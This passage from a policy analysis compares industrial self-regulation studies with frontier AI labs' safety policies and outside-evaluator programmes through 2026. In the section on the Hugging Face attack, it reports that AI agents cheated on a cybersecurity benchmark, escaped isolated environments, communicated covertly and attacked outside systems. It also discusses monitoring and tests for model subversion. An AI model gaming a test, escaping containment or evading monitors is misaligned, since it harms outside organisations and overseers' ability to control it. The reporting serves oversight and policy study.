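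Threatening organisations with punishment when they promise to regulate themselves can also backfire. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when officials watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel's explanation is that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply. Facilities with a poor record of compliance, which most needed to improve, also followed through less often.

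This finding is compatible with King and Lenox's call for more sanctions, because a regulator can inspect everyone regularly and keep the power to punish without using a threat to extract each promise. Short and Toffel themselves concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Companies also need to believe that the government will keep its side of a bargain. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compared pollution agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and found that companies and officials carried them out when regulators could credibly commit to their objectives. That commitment is harder to make where many bodies share power and any of them may reopen the question. American AI policy has this problem, as the federal government is trying to displace state laws.

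### Early and late joiners

In 1994 the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry agreed on a scheme called Climate Challenge, under which power companies would voluntarily promise to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The scheme was an open attempt to forestall regulation, and the department said on its website that a successful voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Companies chose their own commitments and could leave at any time without penalty.

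Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, examined 132 large utilities, of which 62 had joined by the official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Comparing the groups' emissions directly would be misleading, because the companies that joined might have cut their emissions anyway. They therefore estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never, given its circumstances, and tested whether those estimates helped to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

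The early joiners reduced their emissions by 14.1 percent relative to utilities that stayed out. Participants as a whole reduced theirs by 1.6 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Late joiners did not differ significantly from non-participants.

Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealing with regulators, were more often members of the trade association, and had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined. By the time they signed, companies could be criticized for staying out, and signing was enough to avoid that criticism. One campaign group put Virginia Power on its list of the country's worst polluters partly because it hadn't joined.

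This programme did become emptier over time, although no member needed to reduce its efforts. Its membership grew, which made it look more successful, but the newcomers added little. Early joiners may have tolerated this because the programme needed broad participation to survive, and a public quarrel could have destroyed it.

The best-prepared utilities joined Climate Challenge first, whereas in the chemical industry the dirtier firms joined Responsible Care. The two schemes offered different rewards. Companies that had already cut emissions could get credit under Climate Challenge if the government later created a market in emission permits. Responsible Care offered a kind of insurance against blame, which was worth most to companies that expected to be blamed. The rewards of a voluntary scheme can therefore determine who joins it, as well as how members behave afterwards.

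Hospitals showed a similar difference between early and late adopters. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examines how more than 2,700 American hospitals decided whether to adopt total quality management, a method in which staff continually measure and improve their work. Early adopters adapted the method to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version. A document or programme that closely resembles everyone else's may therefore be a warning sign, though the resemblance could equally mean that the standard version is good.

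Kennedy and Fiss (2009) complicate this account in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, arguing that early and late adopters alike respond to how they frame the decision, and that economic and social considerations interact. Timing is best treated as a rough guide to motive, since a late adopter may have a real problem that the practice solves, and an early one may want publicity.

### How far the conditions hold for AI labs

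Judging by the studies, a few conditions separated real adoption from empty adoption. The table compares these conditions with those at the frontier labs.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure results | Emission reports exposed Responsible Care | Mostly absent |
| Independent inspection | Present in nuclear power and ISO 14001, absent from Responsible Care | Growing, mostly on terms the labs agree to |
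| A regulator able to punish | Nuclear plants; close surveillance under the Clean Air Act | Partial, through state and EU law |
| Early adoption after earlier investment | Early joiners of Climate Challenge | Holds for some labs, not for most signatories at Seoul |
| The practice helps the company itself | Early adopters among hospitals | Holds for monitoring, much less for pauses |
| Limited competition | Nuclear power | Absent |

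Nuclear power, like AI, has few companies and a small chance of a very large accident. Private inspection worked in nuclear power partly because it didn't put any company at a disadvantage. An electricity company with a local monopoly lost few customers when it shut a reactor for repairs, but an AI lab that delays a model can't count on keeping its customers.

The evidence on early adoption is more hopeful for the labs that wrote safety policies before governments asked for them. The utilities that joined Climate Challenge early made real cuts. But they were also under the most political pressure, and the study ended with the programme in 2000, so it can't show whether their efforts would have lasted once the pressure had gone. Labs have had less time than the utilities to establish a record, and have changed their policies more often.

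Regulation is improving. California's SB 53 makes large developers answerable for the frameworks they publish, whereas neither Responsible Care nor Climate Challenge made its members answerable in this way. But because labs write the frameworks themselves, they may sometimes respond to pressure by weakening their written commitments instead of failing to follow them.

Measurement is the largest gap. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry because every sizeable factory had to report the same chemicals in the same units. They chose emissions over accidents because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a firm's performance, and the catastrophes that frontier safety policies address are rarer still. Testing whether a lab's safeguards work will require more frequent events, such as planted attacks, where researchers can measure how often the lab's monitoring catches them. Labs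 could report that figure in a common form, but only someone with access to their systems could check it.

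## Frontier safety policies from 2023 to 2026

Frontier safety policies are among the best-documented practices that labs took from outside. Anthropic has published each major version of its policy since 2023, so a reader can compare what the proposers asked for with what the companies wrote and what remained in 2026.

### The original proposal

METR listed five components of a good policy when it described the idea in September 2023:

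- Limits: the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to keep scaling, which means building more capable models.
- Protections: the safeguards a lab needs to contain the risks it already faces.
- Evaluation: tests that catch early signs of a model approaching a limit.
- Response: readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and the lab can't improve its protections quickly.
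- Accountability: ways for outsiders to verify that the lab is keeping its promises and to criticise the policy, and a guard against rushed or opaque changes.

METR illustrated the scheme with a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The lab would need to be confident that nobody could get such help from the model or steal its weights. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. A second example was "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. For still more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a lab might commit to an indefinite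 pause.

METR also foresaw that careful labs might stop scaling while careless ones continued, and suggested an escape clause. A lab could keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

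### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, the level for models that showed signs of dangerous abilities but not ones yet useful to an attacker. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before reaching ASL-3. The policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with its models.

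OpenAI published its frontier safety policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. OpenAI's later policy requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach the higher "Critical" threshold. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Sixteen companies then pledged in the Seoul commitments to adopt such policies, which three companies already had. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025, when the newer adopters included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, the Emirati company G42 and the coding start-up Magic.

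Developers adopted the name more widely than the content. The policy from Cohere, a Canadian developer, mostly addressed malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were common topics across the policies, but only some covered autonomous replication, the danger METR had studied most closely. The table compares the proposal with Anthropic's first policy and METR's later count.

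| Point | METR's proposal (2023) | Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Policies that included it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Specific observations that make further scaling unsafe | Levels up to ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 to follow | 9 of 12 |
| Required safeguards | Protections matched to each danger | Defined for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | 11 for securing weights, 12 for safeguards on release |
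| Duty to stop | Pause until protections catch up, with a declared exception | Pause or delay, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" | 9 for release, 8 for development |
| Outside checking | Outsiders can verify compliance and criticise | The board approves changes | 12, as intentions |

The counts overstate how closely the policies follow the proposal. Naver promised to halt releases and Nvidia to halt development under some conditions, but METR found no capability thresholds in either policy, so an outsider would struggle to know when the promises applied.

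### How much the policies commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies in finer detail, against 65 weighted criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a framework that team member Siméon Campos and others had proposed earlier that year.

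Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion.

| Area | What a good policy should contain | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown dangers and models the harm they could do | 16% | 47% |
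| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it will accept, in measurable terms | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, so low marks against their standards are unsurprising. Companies have less excuse for falling short of the peer ceiling, because each practice behind it was already in at least one rival's policy. The gap is widest in governance, where good practice is well known and costs little. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Appointing someone with the power to object limits managers' freedom to act, which may explain the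 reluctance.

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them, and said they "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without clear justification. They concluded that the policies are better suited to internal risk management than to external accountability.

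The scores measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. They are still good evidence that many of the policies were diluted when companies adopted them, because a document with few definite promises has little to weaken later.

### What Anthropic's policy achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer make a convincing case that its models couldn't help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that they could. The safeguards included classifiers (smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers) and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy.

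*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this worked. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and after joining Anthropic he worked mainly on its policy. By his account, researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that had been blocked, judged requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models applied the same rules. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some teams would not have helped and the protection would have been weak.

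He has a stake in the subject, since he led the 2026 rewrite, but he is unsure that resistance to jailbreaks on these topics deserved all the effort it received. He also suspects that the company's security work focused too much on protecting weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and that many ordinary improvements lost out as a result.

Anthropic could also relax the policy when it became inconvenient. Some staff believed that ASL-3 security should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time available. In the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic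 published the change and called it minor.

Anthropic had made similar changes in October 2024. It reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. It also changed autonomous replication from a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first set required ASL-3 protection. Both changes have sensible explanations, but they also reduced what the policy required.

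### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company had previously promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do is clearest for models that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-equipped states, could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. For its own models at that level, Anthropic promises specific work, which may or may not make them safe. It will carry out ambitious security research projects, log and analyse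 all critical AI development work inside the company, test its models' alignment systematically, and make its internal attacks on its own safeguards more effective than those of the outsiders it pays to find flaws.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay models this capable in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic built such a model with two rivals three months behind, one careful and one careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its rivals would be safe. People worried about a race would most want somebody to stop in that situation.

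Three practices partly replace the old duty.

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as goals it will openly grade itself on, not hard commitments.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from all its public models and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would create much the same danger anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve the report.
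- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model at the highest level and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may publish their criticisms but not confidential information. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

The rules for going ahead resemble METR's 2023 escape clause, since both require a lab to admit the danger and press for regulation. But in METR's version a lab stopped unless it could justify continuing, while under version 3.0 Anthropic continues unless one of two unusual situations arises.

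Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4.

Other labs had already made their safety commitments depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax a safeguard if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies assessed their risk relative to their competitors', and warned that this could lead companies to lower their standards together. Google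 DeepMind had also weakened its pledge to pause.

### The case against binding promises

Anthropic's official explanation was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer stops while others continue. Anthropic added that its tests had been far less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

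Karnofsky said the main purpose of the rewrite was to fix design flaws. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, so neither politics nor a sudden danger had prompted it. Scaling policies were meant to make labs work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices, and build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause was never a core goal, though some critics had assumed it was.

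Karnofsky thought the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable, as with resistance to jailbreaks. But staff generally understood the next level to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Otherwise, the company could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline moved.

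He also worried about honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

Labs report danger more honestly when the penalty for doing so is lower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that failing to report a real danger would eventually cost a lab 20 units, and that declaring a threshold crossed would cost it 100 because it would have to pause. A lab that weighed only these costs would never declare, even if it were certain of the danger. If declaring cost only 5, the lab would declare once it thought the chance of danger exceeded 25 percent. Critics object that with a lower penalty, much less happens after a report.

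Another way to relieve the pressure is to have someone outside the company judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky sees value in outside review but thinks it is too early for a firm commitment. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise Anthropic in ways it couldn't answer without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the work. His reasons are plausible, but for now the company still judges whether its own models have crossed its thresholds.

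### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had encouraged people to read the duty to pause as firm. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's work on the subject, Anthropic said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of scaling policies, presented them to people who wanted a pause as a concrete proposal under which labs could scale only if evaluations allowed it.

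Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic had abandoned. Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made those commitments. The version of the post on the forum LessWrong quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and claimed to have been right to call it empty. A reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said so in advance.

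Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people easily got the impression that the commitments were unconditional, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. He wants readers to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming any loosening is wrong.

The history of the exception supports the critics more than this reply suggests. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 promise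 was therefore close to unconditional, and Anthropic made it much more conditional before dropping it.

Anthropic changed the policy publicly, through its own procedure, before the duty to pause had applied, so it did not break the rule. But a promise to stop is valuable because it still holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it expected stopping to become expensive. People who had relied on the promise lost most of what it offered them.

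Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and thought other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also thought a report admitting a high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that if it kept the promise and then invoked the exception, it would have a reason to play down the danger. They preferred an open change, especially since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any better protection that a competitor used at similar cost.

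Their criticisms are mostly about what Anthropic could still have promised without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying the most capable models. They also argue that a company that blames collective action should campaign harder for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's post made the same complaint more sharply, saying that the weakened commitments had been expected and that Karnofsky's passive attitude to government action was sadder.

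### Applying the tests of hollowing

A safety practice can be tested for hollowing by asking whether it has changed a decision, whether an outsider could see it fail, and who can change the practice. The results differ across the four points of comparison.

Thresholds have changed decisions. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out danger, and OpenAI put research on hold in August 2026 when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. But outsiders would struggle to tell if a threshold had failed, because each lab interprets its own tests. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with the much higher one of compressing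 two years of progress into one year. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which met part of what crossing the old threshold would have required. The biological weapons threshold still works, but the AI research threshold has lost much of its function, since it will now trigger action later and require less.

**Required safeguards** do best, at least at ASL-3. The ASL-3 measures are in place and have a practical effect, which customers notice when the classifiers block a harmless request. Outsiders can test the measures by trying to get around them, and Anthropic pays people who succeed. The company could weaken the measures, but version 3.0 of its policy commits it to keep or improve them regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so they had no working function to lose.

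**The duty to stop** led to no pause that Anthropic has reported, but the condition for one may never have arisen. Outsiders could hardly have known if the duty had failed, because Anthropic itself decided whether it applied. The company could also change the duty, but only with the board's approval, and Karnofsky needed a year to get its withdrawal through. The withdrawal was an honest revision, because Anthropic announced it and gave reasons. If the company had kept the clause while its staff felt pressure never to trigger it, the clause would probably have become hollow. The two conditional promises that remain are weaker. They depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic will seldom have, so they hardly function as a duty to stop. Karnofsky himself considers both their benefits and their drawbacks fairly low. The policy is still called the Responsible Scaling Policy,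 so someone who knows only the name may still think that it limits scaling.

**Outside checking** was limited from the start. In 2025 few companies described an independent check, and no evidence suggests that one ever stopped a release. Companies adopted a diluted form of the idea, though Anthropic's is becoming less diluted. Anthropic must commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. It also began seeking outside review before its policy required it, and METR has examined parts of its risk reports. Since version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic's managers need the Trust's approval for the reviewer they choose, and the Trust can request a review that they would not have sought.

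## Outside evaluators inside the labs in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked outside the labs and published on the labs' terms. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results (METR, 2026). METR also reviewed one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

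By mid-November both companies had agreed to let evaluators work inside, where they can see much more. The companies differed greatly in how freely they let evaluators talk to staff and publish.

### Access, independence and freedom to publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* had recommended in January that assessors get deep access to non-public information. Someone who tests only a finished model can report how it performed, but not how the developer trained it or what the staff had already noticed. In October METR proposed that evaluators studying whether an unreleased model might act against its developer should have roughly the access of an employee who works on the same questions, including the training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To investigate an incident, METR wanted to read transcripts, interview employees and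 examine the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, did not meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already had a joint business group.

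On publication, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely release of its assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The more a lab shows its evaluators, the more it will want to limit what they publish. Suppose a lab has discovered a training method that doubles the speed at which its models improve. Evaluators have to know about the method to judge how soon dangerous abilities may arrive, but if they published it, rivals could copy it.

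### The attack on Hugging Face and the September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Business Standard reported that they escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and kept up the attack for several days, and that hundreds of agents eventually joined.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. OpenAI had admitted outsiders before anyone pledged to do so, but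 the visits were too short for the investigators to read the evidence themselves.

METR also began investigating related incidents at Anthropic, whose Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models, with embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise and give evaluators "employee-like access". That phrase is vague, because few employees of a large company can see everything, and a lab could honestly use it to describe either broad or limited access.

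Officials were also asking for information. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The White House Accord, which promised outside audits, had come the day before.

### Bargaining and dismissals

Reuters reported in mid-October that, while negotiating the details, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story, adds that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. Another source said the sticking point was the overlap between intellectual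 property and evidence of risk.

The same month, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, citing its policies on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believed the cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. That week David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* treated the departures as signs of the same cultural problem, though Robinson left by choice and gave his own reasons.

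The two accounts of the dismissals could both be partly true. If an employee was fired for telling an evaluator something the company classes as sensitive, the firing was both for breaking a confidentiality rule and over contact with an evaluator. People still disagree about whether the rule was the real reason and whether it should apply to evaluators at all, and outsiders don't know what information was involved. Either way, other employees have reason to be careful. An evaluator inside OpenAI depends on engineers volunteering what they know, and they are less likely to do so without a written rule on what they may share.

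### Two programmes

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. The six work under binding confidentiality agreements and apart from METR's other researchers, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects can't see their work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

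METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without Anthropic's approval. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

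OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each for a different job:

- Apollo Research will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test the company's monitoring again.
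- Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies in the later stages of training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; unclear for the others |
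| Duration | Eight weeks, as announced in September | Four months for Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Systems open to them | Tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Different for each: for example, selected unreleased models, training records and monitoring data |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce speak to staff OpenAI has approved; no access to internal Slack |
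| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may criticise publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | No veto | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it can use from conversations |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; unclear for the others |

Anthropic's programme comes close to what Amodei promised. The main exception is model architecture, which Anthropic withholds because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter a good deal, because an evaluator who doesn't know a model's design can't easily tell whether its written reasoning still reflects how it thinks.

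The agreement also covers most of what METR proposed the day before Anthropic announced it. METR can talk to staff, publish without permission and describe the limits of its access. These terms are much better than those of METR's review five days later, which the two sides had agreed on earlier and which still included a veto.

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had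 proposed in October. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors have deep access to the models and tools that matter most for checking its current safety claims. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and this freedom matters more for finding unexpected faults than the number of assessors does.

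Under Apollo's rule on conversations, an engineer's remark isn't enough to publish a claim. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip. But if the only engineer who knows the system was off isn't on the approved list, Apollo may never hear of it.

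The July and August pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms than either programme. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's terms partly provide it.

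### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, as well as about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

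METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check.

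METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with the actual 1.9 times. Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about twelve times as productive with AI as without it. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal polls and because individual speed is not the same as the company's speed.

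The result bears directly on Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for models that compress two years of progress into one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy measures progress against the rate from 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later period. But an outsider could now argue about the threshold with evidence from inside the company, which nobody could have done a year earlier.

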